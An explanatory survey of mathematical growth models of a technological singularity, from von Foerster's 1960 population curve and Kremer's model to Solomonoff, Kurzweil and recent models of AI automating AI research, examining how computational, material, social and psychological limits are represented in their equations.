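# Human, Social and Resource Limits in Models of a Technological Singularity

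## What it means for a growth model to include a limit

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology, and AI in particular, improves so fast that human affairs could not go on as before. Since 1960, demographers, computer scientists and economists have written growth models of such a change. These are sets of equations for how fast a quantity such as technology, AI capability or economic output grows, based on its present level and its inputs. Some of these models contain a finite-time singularity, a date at which the quantity becomes infinite. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings of "singularity", one of which is infinite progress, and notes that few people, if any, find that one plausible. Chips, electricity, time, legal permission or people's willingness to cooperate would run short first. Much of the argument over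 these models concerns which shortages the equations include and whether adding the missing ones would change the result.

### The basic equation

The AI version of the idea goes back to 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) makes explicit that the design process repeats, with each system better than the last at designing its successor. The term now covers any rapidly accelerating AI progress caused by AI systems improving AI systems.

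The usual way to write this down is

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the level of capability or technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k is a constant that sets the general pace. The exponent r determines how strongly the current level of A affects the speed of further improvement. Doubling A multiplies that speed by 2^r, which is 2 when r = 1, about 1.7 when r = 0.8, and about 2.3 when r = 1.2. Growth is linear when r = 0, exponential when r = 1, and hyperbolic when r is above 1, in which case A reaches infinity at a definite date.

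Small differences in r matter enormously, though not at first. Start with A = 1 and k = 0.1 a year:

| Year | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 25 | 7.6 | 12 | 32 |
| 40 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 49 | 30 | 134 | 312.5 million |
| 50 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

The time until the singularity is the sum of the times A takes to grow by each small amount dA. Each step takes dA/(kA^r), and when r is above 1, these times shrink fast enough that their sum from A = 1 to infinity is finite. The sum is 1/(k(r − 1)), which is 50 years when k = 0.1 and r = 1.2.

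In year 10 the three curves are close enough for ordinary measurement error to hide the difference. Ord warns that the outcome near the borderline depends on very fine differences, while the available measures of machine intelligence are rough and noisy.

The formula also shows that asking whether a model "has" a limit is too crude, because the same obstacle can delay the singularity or rule it out, depending on which parameter the modeller has it change. If the obstacle halves k, the singularity moves from year 50 to year 100. If it instead weakens the feedback and lowers r from 1.2 to 1, there is no singularity at any date. In models of AI research, r is itself built from smaller parameters that account for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find.

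### AI research alone, or the whole economy

The variable A can stand for different things. In a model of AI research alone, it usually stands for the quality of algorithms, and the feedback loop runs inside the laboratory. Epoch AI, a research institute, describes the simplest case: once AI can do all of AI research, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, which find still better algorithms. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), is about a loop of this kind with fixed computing power. If it took off, much more advanced AI systems could follow within months, while farms, hospitals and power stations might look the same as before.

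A model of the whole economy follows output, meaning everything that people and machines produce, and the investment that output pays for. In *GATE* (2025), also by Epoch AI, for example, investment buys chips and research, which together determine effective compute, the amount of computing hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms run on it. As effective compute grows, AI can take over a larger share of work tasks, output rises, and part of the increase goes back into investment. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines a technological loop, in which progress in one field of research speeds up the others, with an economic loop, in which higher output finances more research.

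The distinction matters because a limit can bind in one setting and have little effect in the other. A rule that only human judges may decide cases would restrict the legal system's output but barely slow a laboratory's work on algorithms. A shortage of chips for experiments could stall that work while firms kept installing existing AI systems.

Claims about the economy also need a threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, review three arguments for and nine against the view that AI able to broadly replace human labour would make the world economy grow about ten times faster. They call growth explosive when world output in a year exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. This definition excludes a recovery towards an earlier peak. If a disaster cut output from 100 to 60 and output rose to 85 the next year, the increase of more than 40% would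 not count, because output would still be below 100.

Davidson and colleagues instead use "explosive" to mean growth that is faster than exponential. An economy growing at a steady 35% a year is explosive on the 30% definition but only exponential on theirs. An economy whose growth rate kept rising slowly, from 2% to 2.1% to 2.2% and so on, would be explosive on their definition but not, at those rates, on the 30% one. The 30% threshold is more useful for judging limits because it sets a specific growth rate that a limit either prevents or doesn't.

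### Four kinds of limit

Limits have different sources. Computational limits come from chips and algorithms. For example, *GATE* cites work by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph on how the time data takes to travel between chips could severely restrict training runs somewhere beyond 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP (floating point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer). Adding chips in parallel does not speed up steps that have to happen one after another.

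Material limits come from energy, land and minerals. Land is the classic example because investment can improve it but cannot create much more of it. Economists call such an input non-accumulable.

Social limits come from law, from how firms and researchers coordinate, and from how quickly organisations adopt a technology. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of a law that keeps AI out of courtrooms or hospitals unless a human supervises it adequately. Even if the AI could do the job alone, the work would go only as fast as the human could supervise it.

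Psychological limits come from people's attention, preferences, trust and patience. For example, chess programs beat every human player, but top players still earn money at tournaments because watching humans is part of what audiences want. Patience affects how much people will give up now for a larger income later.

The boundaries between these categories are unclear. If a statute requires a doctor's signature on every treatment, the limit is social, and if patients refuse treatment without a human doctor, it is psychological, but the two can be identical in the equations. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same formula for tasks that need human supervision and for goods that people want other humans to make, with some share of tasks staying unautomated in both cases. The origin of a limit still matters because it affects how long the limit will last. A parliament can quickly repeal the statute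 but not the patients' preference, though that may fade as they get used to machines.

### Five ways of handling a limit

The fullest treatment gives a limit its own equation, so that it tightens or loosens as the rest of the model moves. In *GATE*, hardware efficiency H is the amount of computation that a dollar of hardware delivers in a year. It grows at the rate

(dH/dt)/H = θ · H^(−φ) · I^λ

where I is spending on hardware research and θ is a scaling constant. A positive φ makes each further gain harder than the last, and λ sets how much extra spending helps. Software efficiency has an equation of the same form with its own numbers. Money can therefore push the hardware limit back, and a run of the model shows how far and when. Modellers have done the same for material limits. Sandberg describes a 1979 model by Rein Taagepera in which a separate equation tracks the depletion of nonrenewable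 resources as population and technology grow.

A simpler way to include a limit is as a fixed parameter, a number that the modeller chooses before the run and that nothing in the run can change. *GATE* treats patience this way, using a discount rate that sets how much less a unit of consumption is worth for coming later. A user can try a high rate and see investment in AI fall, but the model cannot show people becoming more or less patient as their incomes multiply. The Forethought model also fixes its stock of computing power, which strengthens its claim that progress could accelerate. If progress accelerates without any new chips, a halt in chip manufacture does not refute the claim.

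Modellers can also set a ceiling, a level that the quantity cannot pass. The standard form is the logistic equation, in which growth looks exponential at first and then slows toward zero as the quantity nears its upper bound. *GATE* includes upper bounds on hardware and software efficiency. Ord lists several possible ceilings on AI, including the best possible silicon chip and the information missing from the available training data, and he points out that an explosion might stop well short of the limits of intelligence itself.

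Whether a limit matters depends on how high it is. Take the curve with r = 1.2 and let A be world output. Annual growth passes 30% around year 31, when output is a little over a hundred times its starting level. A hard stop at 50 times the starting level would prevent explosive growth altogether, while a hard stop at 1,000 times would come in year 37, after about six years of explosive growth. Both models include a limit, but only the lower one is a binding constraint on the claim that growth will be explosive, meaning that it changes the outcome within the range at issue. Erdil and Besiroglu make the same point about resources: some constraint must eventually stop growth, but it still has to be shown that the constraint arrives soon enough.

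Modellers sometimes name a limit and then explicitly assume it away. In one argument, Erdil and Besiroglu consider what happens if AI takes over 90% of tasks while people keep the rest. To simplify, they let the input to the automated tasks be infinite. Output then rises 100-fold if the elasticity of substitution is one half. (This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and below 1 the scarcer input holds back output.) They estimate that all the computing hardware in the world at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers, and their argument does not cover making more chips. The 100-fold figure therefore depends on the assumption of infinite input. If AI only added nine times the existing input to each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation.

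A model may also omit a limit entirely, with no equation, number or condition to represent it. *GATE* does not represent the supply and quality of training data, or rules that reserve occupations such as lawyer or judge for humans. Omitting a limit has the same arithmetic effect as setting it to infinity, but readers cannot see the omission in the equations, so they depend on the modellers to disclose it. Epoch AI does list both of these omissions. Omissions can also lower a forecast. *GATE* leaves out any effect of AI on research outside computing, which its documentation says may make its results too conservative. This effect was left out partly because including it would produce hyperbolic growth under many parameter values, and the method used to solve the model handles unbounded future consumption poorly.

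### A hard case: a legal cap on training runs

Suppose a government forbids training runs above a certain size. Erdil and Besiroglu discuss such restrictions and think they would be enforceable for some time, because runs beyond about 10^27 FLOP have a large physical footprint. The cap is a social limit because it comes from a law, but it acts entirely through compute, so in an equation it looks just like a shortage of chips. *GATE* treats this limit as a ceiling by letting users impose an artificial cap on large training runs to represent regulation.

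A legal cap on training computation would be a weaker limit than it looks. *GATE* measures training in effective compute, whereas a statute would more likely count raw operations, which an inspector can check. Studies that *GATE* cites estimate that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every 9 to 16 months. If that pace held up under the cap, a fixed limit on raw operations would allow about 13 to 100 times as much effective compute after five years. A model that holds the cap constant in effective compute therefore assumes that the legal limit is repeatedly tightened. Developers could also use more computation when running the system instead of when training it. In an example from *GATE*, up to 100 times more computation at run time makes a training run of 10^30 FLOP equivalent to one of 10^31.

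The cap would also affect research and the economy unevenly. It stops laboratories from training larger systems, but firms could still run more copies of the systems they have, so output could keep rising for a while after progress in the most capable systems had slowed.

Unlike a physical bound on chip efficiency, a legal cap might weaken because people would profit from breaking it. Erdil and Besiroglu expect the potential value of AI to create strong incentives to lift or evade such rules, and they expect enforcement to require ever wider surveillance as training gets cheaper. To capture this, a modeller would have to give the cap its own equation, with enforcement weakening as the forgone output grows. In *GATE*, the cap stays at the level the user sets.

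## Early models: population and resources on one side, computing on the other

The oldest growth models with a finite-time singularity track people, technology and sometimes a stock of resources, but not computing. The feedback runs through births, because more people make more inventions, which keep more people alive. In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a model in which computing grows while the number of human researchers stays constant. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil later centred their models on computing too. The two families use much the same mathematics but have very different limits, and only the population models have been tested at length against data.

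### People, inventions and more people

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population covering about two thousand years. As Taagepera (2014), in *A world population growth model*, gives it, the formula was

P = 179 billion / (2026.9 − t)^0.99

where P is population and t is the calendar year. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero late in 2026, and the title of the paper named the day, Friday 13 November, which was Heinz von Foerster's birthday. In the notation dA/dt = kA^r, the exponent r is about 2, so each doubling of the population also doubles its percentage growth rate.

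Crowding slows the growth of most animal populations. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), von Foerster and his two students thought humans might be an exception because they can communicate and form "coalitions" to solve shared problems. A larger population would then cooperate more and grow faster.

Kremer (1993) gave the curve an economic explanation. The basic version, as Sandberg sets it out, has three equations:

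Y = Y₀(AL)^(1−α)

dA/dt = B·L·A

Y/L = ȳ

Y is output, L is population, A is technology, and α lies between 0 and 1. Because the exponent 1 − α is below 1, doubling the population with the same technology less than doubles output, as expected when land does not grow with the number of people working it. In the second equation, technology grows in proportion to the number of people who might invent something. The third fixes income per head at subsistence level, ȳ.

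Income per head works out at Y₀A^(1−α)/L^α. For it to stay constant, population must grow (1−α)/α times as fast as technology in percentage terms. Technology grows at the rate BL, so

dL/dt = [B(1−α)/α]·L²

The exponent is 2 for any value of α, so scarce land makes the constant smaller and delays the infinity but can't prevent it.

As evidence for the feedback, Kremer found that the growth rate of population was proportional to population size over most of history. He also found that, among societies that had no technological contact with one another, those that started with more people had faster technological change and population growth.

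The model's weak point is its assumption that income per person stays fixed at ȳ. This is an assumption about behaviour as well as poverty, because it means every gain in output supports more people and none of it raises living standards. If parents take part of the gain as income and have fewer children, the feedback from technology to population weakens or stops.

### Resources with an equation of their own

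Taagepera had been working on the same feedback since the 1970s. His 1979 model, which Sandberg's survey reproduces, adds nonrenewable resources, R. With K for the largest population that technology and resources can support, the first two equations are

dP/dt = k₀ · [1 − e^(−aT^n)] · [1 − P/K] · P, where K = f·T^q·R/(R + R₀)

dT/dt = h · [P/(U + P)]^m · T

Here T is technology and the other letters are constants. In the first bracket, technology raises the population's growth rate, up to a maximum of k₀. The second bracket reduces growth to zero as P approaches K, which rises with technology but collapses once resources fall well below R₀. In the second equation, more people speed up invention while the population is small compared with U, but beyond that size extra people add almost nothing.

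Taagepera tried two equations for resource depletion. In the first, resources fall at a rate proportional to VTP/(V + T)², where V is a critical level of technology. Resource use per person rises until T reaches V, then declines because an advanced society recycles most of its materials. In the second, the rate is proportional to TP/(V + T), so use per person levels off but does not decline.

At the start the population is small, technology is primitive and resources are plentiful, and the equations produce hyperbolic growth. What happens next depends on which of these conditions ends first:

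- If resources run short first, the population levels off and probably declines.
- If technology passes V first, recycling or stable use per person buys time, and hyperbolic growth continues until one of the other two changes arrives.
- If the population passes U while resources remain, technology settles into exponential growth at the rate h. The growth rate of the population rises with technology, so the population grows doubly exponentially, at least while that rate is still well below k₀.

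None of these paths reaches infinity, and limited resources are only part of the reason. Even with unlimited resources, the population could never grow faster than k₀ a year, which reflects how fast people can have children. Sandberg adds that the model can still switch from one kind of growth to another over very short periods, so abrupt change is possible without a singularity.

World3, the computer model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, took resource limits much further. It links food, industry, population, pollution and a finite stock of nonrenewable resources. As the stock shrinks, extraction gets harder and ties up more of industry's capital:

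industrial output = capital × other factors × (1 − share of capital used for extraction)

Growth therefore stops well before resources run out. In the model's reference run, population reaches six billion in 2000, peaks at seven billion in 2030 and then falls. The figure for 2000 was almost exactly right, but the peak was too low. The United Nations put the population at about 8.2 billion in 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). World3 also adds all fuels and minerals together, so it cannot represent a shortage of one alongside a surplus of another.

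The city-growth model of Bettencourt and colleagues (2007) treats resources differently again. Sandberg describes a city of size X whose output is Y₀X^β. Some of the output pays for upkeep, at a cost of M per unit of city, and the rest pays for expansion at a cost of E per unit:

dX/dt = (Y₀/E)·X^β − (M/E)·X

When β is below 1, upkeep eventually uses up all available resources and growth stops, much as an animal stops growing. Bettencourt and colleagues found that β is above 1 for measures of wealth and innovation, so larger cities produce more per head. With β above 1, growth approaches a finite-time singularity, provided there are enough resources.

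They did not think a city could reach that point, because resources would run short first and growth would reverse. The same feedback that drove the boom then speeds the decline, since a smaller city produces less per head and has even more trouble covering its upkeep. Only an innovation that loosens the constraint can restart growth, and the time available for the next innovation shrinks in proportion to 1/X^(β−1), where X is the city's size at the start of the cycle.

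If β is 1.2, each cycle makes the city ten times larger, and the first cycle lasts 50 years, then the next three last about 32, 20 and 13 years. Infinitely many innovations would have to arrive within about 135 years. The limit in this model is how fast people can come up with major innovations, and the model has no equation for that.

### How the population curve failed

The 1960 curve matched the actual population well for a surprisingly long time. In this table, the curve's values come from the formula, and the actual populations are the mean estimates that Taagepera compiled. The growth rates are averages over the ten years before each date.

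| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth on the curve (% a year) | Actual growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 | 4.7 | 1.3 |

For 2020 the formula gives 26 billion.

Writers disagree about when the forecast failed. Sandberg says the population has not fitted hyperbolic growth since 1970. SciTechDaily says it began to fall behind the forecast around 1993, and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found it still ahead of schedule in 1994. The date depends on whether one looks at the growth rate or the total population. Annual growth peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, according to IBTimes UK, but the curve required it to keep rising. The population had been ahead of the curve, however, and slower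 growth did not use up that lead until the early 1990s, so the failure appeared in the total about thirty years after it appeared in the growth rate. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science, in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right".

The fit also depends on the choice of data. When Taagepera refitted the curve using only the years from 400 to 1900, it reached infinity in 1980 and the exponent r rose to about 2.4. The actual population was already 11% below that curve in 1940.

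The main change was that people had fewer children. SciTechDaily reports that the world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Taagepera attributes the slowdown to technology raising living standards, which in turn reduces births, largely through contraception. In Kremer's basic model, technology could only raise the population, but after 1960 it was also giving people reasons and means to have smaller families.

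Two models attribute the slowdown in population growth to resource limits, but their fit to the data doesn't establish the cause. *A global model of population-resource interaction* (Badger, 2003) fits twentieth-century data with a model in which technology first speeds up population growth and declining resources then slow it. Taagepera's 2014 model, in which the Earth's limited carrying capacity slows growth, fits the population record since the year 400 to within about 9%, except between 1200 and 1400. Taagepera concedes that his fitted curve doesn't identify the specific process behind the slowdown. The fall in births is evidence against resource limits as the cause, because hunger would have slowed growth largely through more deaths, whereas growth slowed while living standards rose.

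Von Foerster and his students had seen this brake but left it out of the formula. They urged people to halve the birth rate and toyed with the idea of a "people-stat", a device for keeping population at a chosen level. The historian Alan MacEachern points out in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that they never made clear whether they meant birth control or coercion.

The supposed acceleration of population growth had also been interrupted earlier. Taagepera's estimates show 214 million people in the year 1 and 198 million in 400. The economist Javier Birchenall, whose essay in *Science* is the subject of Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), calculates that someone extrapolating Neolithic trends in 200 BCE would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

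A growth model can treat a choice made by millions of people as a constant, and that assumption can hold for centuries. Growth itself can then change the choice, long before any material runs out. AI may not follow the same course as population, because children cost their parents more as incomes rise, while investors in computing may expect larger profits as it improves. But modellers who treat a human choice as a constant still need a reason to think it will stay constant as growth accelerates.

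### Solomonoff's growing community of computer scientists

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) sets time zero at a point when machines can already do the work of human computer scientists. C is the size of the research community, counting both people and machines, and starts at 1, the size of the human community alone. x is the computing power a dollar buys, which also starts at 1, and R here is the rate of spending on AI. If R = 1 and prices did not fall, one year's spending would buy machines equal to the whole human community.

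He needs only two assumptions. Spending adds machines to the community, more of them as computing gets cheaper:

dC/dt = R·x

And the larger the community, the faster computing gets cheaper:

(dx/dt)/x = A·C

The constant A in this equation is (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733, because Solomonoff assumed that human researchers alone would double x every four years.

To combine the two, take the rate of change of the first equation. Since R is constant, it is R·dx/dt. The second equation says that dx/dt = A·C·x, which makes it A·C·(R·x), and R·x is just dC/dt. So

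d²C/dt² = A·C·dC/dt

The right-hand side is the rate of change of A·C²/2. It follows that dC/dt = A·C²/2 plus a constant. At time zero C is 1 and dC/dt is R, so the constant must be R − A/2. The result is

dC/dt = A(C² − 1)/2 + R

For large C this is hyperbolic growth with an exponent of 2, as in the population models. The time C takes to reach infinity is the integral of dC/[A(C² − 1)/2 + R] from C = 1 to infinity. Solomonoff gives 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01, and Sandberg's survey repeats his figures. Evaluating the integral with A = 0.1733 gives 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38 years. The differences are between one and two months, too small to matter.

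The small effect of money is more striking. Spending a hundredth as much makes the wait less than five times as long, because human researchers keep cutting the price of computing whatever the budget is, so a small budget soon buys a lot of computing.

Solomonoff holds the number of human researchers and annual spending fixed. He also keeps A constant, so a researcher of given ability always speeds up progress by the same amount, however many of the easy improvements have already been made. He leaves out chip factories, electricity, the delay between a better design and a working machine, and any loss from having many researchers work at once. In an afterthought to the paper, he argued instead that the parts of one large machine would communicate so well that n times the capacity would yield much more than n times the science.

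He wrote that an infinite result usually means the equations are breaking down, and he thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. His more modest claim was that the research community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in about 11 years if $10 million a year were spent, starting when computing equal to 10,000 human brains cost $100 million (R = 0.1).

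Even this asks a great deal of the hardware. For C to reach 100, the equations need a dollar to buy about 8,700 times as much computing as at the start. Most of that comes at the end. C takes nearly ten years to reach 10 and then about twelve and a half months to go from 10 to 100, and in those months computing has to become a hundred times cheaper. The missing factories and the missing delays would therefore matter well before the date of the singularity. (Solomonoff also describes the speed-up in steps, with the time for prices to halve falling from four years to two once the machines equal the human community.)

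Like subsistence income in Kremer's model, the spending rate R is a human choice represented as a constant. Suppose that R = 0.1 and people become alarmed when C reaches 2. If they keep spending at the same rate, C becomes infinite in 5.7 years. If they permanently cut spending to a tenth of that rate, it takes about 11 years. If they stop buying machines altogether, dC/dt drops to zero at once, however cheap computing becomes. Hanson later built a model in which the supply of investment depends on people's patience, whereas Solomonoff takes annual spending as given.

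He did worry about whether people could keep up. A research community a hundred times larger might produce a century's worth of inventions in a year, from relativity and aeroplanes to lasers and computers, and any one of them could take a person years to understand. He called the effect "future shock". Earlier societies had time to adjust because new technology arrived slowly, yet he thought they had often used it badly. He proposed that the machines explain each new technology, and he thought people would be foolish to use one that no machine could help them understand. If they took that advice, the speed of human understanding would limit how fast inventions came into use. Taagepera raises a related concern at the end of his 2014 paper, that people will have to retrain more and more often and "a psychological limit may set in", but neither man put these concerns into an equation.

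### Moravec, Kurzweil and the missing feedback

Moravec's models, as Sandberg reports them, are even simpler. Computer speed V grows exponentially with knowledge X, so V = e^X. If a constant number of humans do all the research, knowledge grows steadily at dX/dt = 1, and computer speed grows exponentially over time, as in Moore's law. If computers do all the research, dX/dt = e^X, and knowledge becomes infinite in finite time, which is a singularity. If both do research, dX/dt = 1 + e^X. Early growth is then almost indistinguishable from the human-only case, but there is still a singularity.

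Moravec thought an exponential effect of knowledge on speed far too optimistic and tried weaker ones. Many of them still produced singularities. The borderline turns out to be extremely fine:

dX/dt = (1 + log X)·X gives X = exp(e^t − 1)

dX/dt = (1 + log² X)·X gives X = exp(tan t)

In the first case, growth is doubly exponential and never reaches infinity. Squaring the logarithm is enough to produce a singularity at t = π/2, or about 1.57, when the first curve has reached only 45. Ord's warning about rough and noisy measurements applies here too.

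Kurzweil's model contains world knowledge W and computing resources N:

dW/dt = c·N·W

With constant N, knowledge grows exponentially. Kurzweil lets N itself grow exponentially, at a rate g from a starting level N₀. Integrating gives

W = W₀ · exp[(cN₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]

which is a double exponential. Sandberg prints a solution of the form exp(Ct²), but that would follow from N growing in a straight line.

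This model has no singularity because it leaves out a feedback: computing resources (N) grow at a steady pace, unaffected by knowledge (W). Sandberg questions this assumption. If more knowledge makes society richer or better at building computers, N ought to rise with W, and any positive feedback of this kind brings the singularity back. For example, if N is proportional to W^0.1, the exponent on W becomes 1.1. In a discussion with Moravec and the writer Vernor Vinge, Kurzweil said he found it hard to justify an exponent above 1 on theoretical grounds, and he tentatively rejected anything faster than a double exponential because infinite information seemed so unlikely. That is a reason to doubt the end of a hyperbolic curve, but a much weaker reason to doubt the years before it, when some other limit might take over.

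Among critics of the computing models, Hamacher pointed to coordination problems and competition that the models leave out, while Modis read the historical evidence for acceleration as half of a logistic curve. To the objection that every technology runs into limits, Kurzweil replied that when one method of computing exhausts its potential, a new one takes its place and exponential growth continues. Successive innovations also sustain growth in the model by Bettencourt and colleagues, but there a late innovation means collapse. Kurzweil's equation has no term for a late replacement. Solomonoff, who relied on the same succession from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, could see enough new technologies coming for several more orders of magnitude, but wrote that beyond those there was only faith based on past performance.

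## Compute and research labour in models of AI improving AI

Several recent models of AI improving AI include two obstacles that Solomonoff and Kurzweil left out: researchers get in one another's way, and good ideas become harder to find. These models start from a growth theory that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995.

### The research equation

With A standing for the efficiency of AI algorithms, Jones's equation is

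dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of a single researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, reflects coordination loss, the progress lost when researchers duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, but if λ = 0.6, they make only about 1.5 times as much. The exponent β measures fishing-out, or how much harder ideas get to find as knowledge grows. When β is above zero, the percentage growth rate of knowledge falls if the number of researchers stays constant, so steady exponential growth needs ever more researchers.

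AI could supply them. Once an AI can do a human researcher's work, the research labour available to a laboratory is its computing power C multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, so L = CA. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ · (CA)^λ · A^(1−β) = δC^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

This has the familiar form dA/dt = kA^r, with k = δC^λ and r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic when λ > β, because growth in the research force then more than offsets ideas getting harder to find.

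With β = 0.4, growth is explosive if λ = 0.6, which gives r = 1.2, but there is no singularity if λ = 0.3, which gives r = 0.9. Starting from A = 1 with k = 0.1 a year, A becomes infinite in year 50 in the first case and has reached only 58 by then in the second. The supply of ideas is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how much productivity researchers lose by working at the same time.

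So λ represents a social limit as a single number. It has to account for how often teams unknowingly run the same experiment, how quickly results reach the people who could use them, and how much time is spent keeping everyone informed. Yet its value stays the same whether the research force numbers in the hundreds or the billions.

Compute, by contrast, appears only in k, so in this equation it affects when the singularity happens but not whether it happens, as long as C is above zero. With λ = 0.6, doubling C moves the singularity from year 50 to year 33, and halving C delays it to year 76.

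Historical data can't fully settle the values of λ and β either. If algorithms improve at a steady percentage rate, the equation requires λ times the growth rate of research labour to equal β times the growth rate of A. Measuring the two growth rates therefore gives only the ratio λ/β, which shows whether r is above 1 but not how far above. For example, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 have the same ratio as λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, but with k = 0.1 the first pair gives a singularity in year 50 and the second in year 100.

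Ord points out that this isn't really a model of an intelligence explosion, because the AI gets cheaper to run but no smarter. He calls the resulting growth in the number of copies a "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound, since a laboratory could also use its researchers to make the AI more intelligent.

### Would copies of an AI work together better than people?

The historical evidence on λ comes from human researchers, but a model of automated research applies it to copies of an AI, possibly in enormous numbers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds that extrapolation implausible. If λ is constant, each doubling of the research force speeds up progress by the same proportion, so a large enough force could achieve any speed. In his example of a factory that makes robots, no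 number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity within ten minutes of joining the team, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

Trammell therefore caps effective research input at the amount of labour that current tools can divide up, coordinate and put back together. Below that cap, it equals the labour available. He calls these tools "parallelization technology". Examples include Anthropic's agent teams, which let many AI agents work on one project, and a factory simulator accurate enough for engineers to test many changes at once.

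In a simple version, the ceiling rises in proportion to A^p, and once it binds, the exponent r becomes 1 + λp − β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, tools that keep pace with the number of researchers (p = 1) leave r at 1.2. If p = 0.8, r falls to 1.08, and the singularity moves from year 50 to year 125 if the ceiling binds from the start. At p = 2/3, growth is only exponential. Trammell describes the same range of outcomes, from no effect, to a slower explosion, to a higher growth rate that doesn't keep rising.

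AI copies may be worse colleagues than people because their errors are highly correlated. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, and he thinks copies of current AI systems vary much less than the members of a human team of the same size. Many experiments also have steps that must wait for earlier ones, which adds to the generation time, the time needed to go once around the loop. A laboratory cannot avoid this wait by trying every possible model at once, because even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model were a single bit, there would be 2^(10 trillion) models to try.

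But AI copies also have large advantages. New copies can start with the same knowledge as the old ones, without years of training, and share code and experiment records. They presumably won't leave to found a competitor. Developers could eventually make them more varied than people, since a neural network is far easier to alter than a brain. Trammell expects replacing human researchers with machines to bring a large one-time improvement in coordination. In Jones's equation, a one-time improvement acts like a higher δ, which makes an explosion happen sooner, but it doesn't raise λ.

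A λ measured on people may therefore be too pessimistic for the first thousand copies and too optimistic for the first billion. Trammell says researchers have barely studied the question. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. The time is fixed because a longer project would also run into fishing-out, and researchers couldn't separate the two effects.

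### The compute bottleneck

So far, the only use of computing has been to run researchers. AI research also needs computing to test ideas, usually by training models. If a laboratory has a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips for experiments, most of the new researchers may end up waiting for results. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, include this by replacing labour with a combination of labour and research compute:

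dA/dt = θ · A^(1−β) · F(K, L)^λ

F(K, L) = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here θ is a scaling constant, K is the computing power for experiments, and L is human labour plus AI labour. F is the resulting research effort, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution σ measures how easily more labour can make up for less compute. When σ = 1, the formula for F becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ).

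Suppose the two inputs have equal weights and both start at 1. Labour then rises to 1,000 while compute stays fixed. If σ = 0.5,

F = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1,000) ≈ 2.0

so a thousand times the labour barely doubles research effort, and infinite labour would exactly double it. If σ = 2,

F = (0.5 + 0.5·√1,000)² ≈ 266

and effort rises about 266-fold. Coordination loss then applies on top of this. With λ = 0.6, research speeds up about 1.5 times in the first case and 28 times in the second.

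Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions for a software-only explosion, in which the chips stay fixed and only the algorithms improve. In terms of λ and β, these are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion | Result with λ = 0.6, β = 0.4, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β | Explosion |
| σ equal to 1 | (1 − γ)λ > β | No explosion, since 0.3 is below 0.4 |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 | No explosion |

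When σ is below 1, fixed compute limits research effort, so extra AI researchers eventually add almost nothing. Progress can then keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as knowledge grows (a negative β). Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without any AI.

The elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour could plausibly be above or below 1. The argument for a value above 1 is that researchers with more time to think can design experiments more carefully and try ideas on small models first. Sceptics answer that ideas eventually have to be tested at full scale and that more thinking can't replace those tests, which would put the elasticity below 1.

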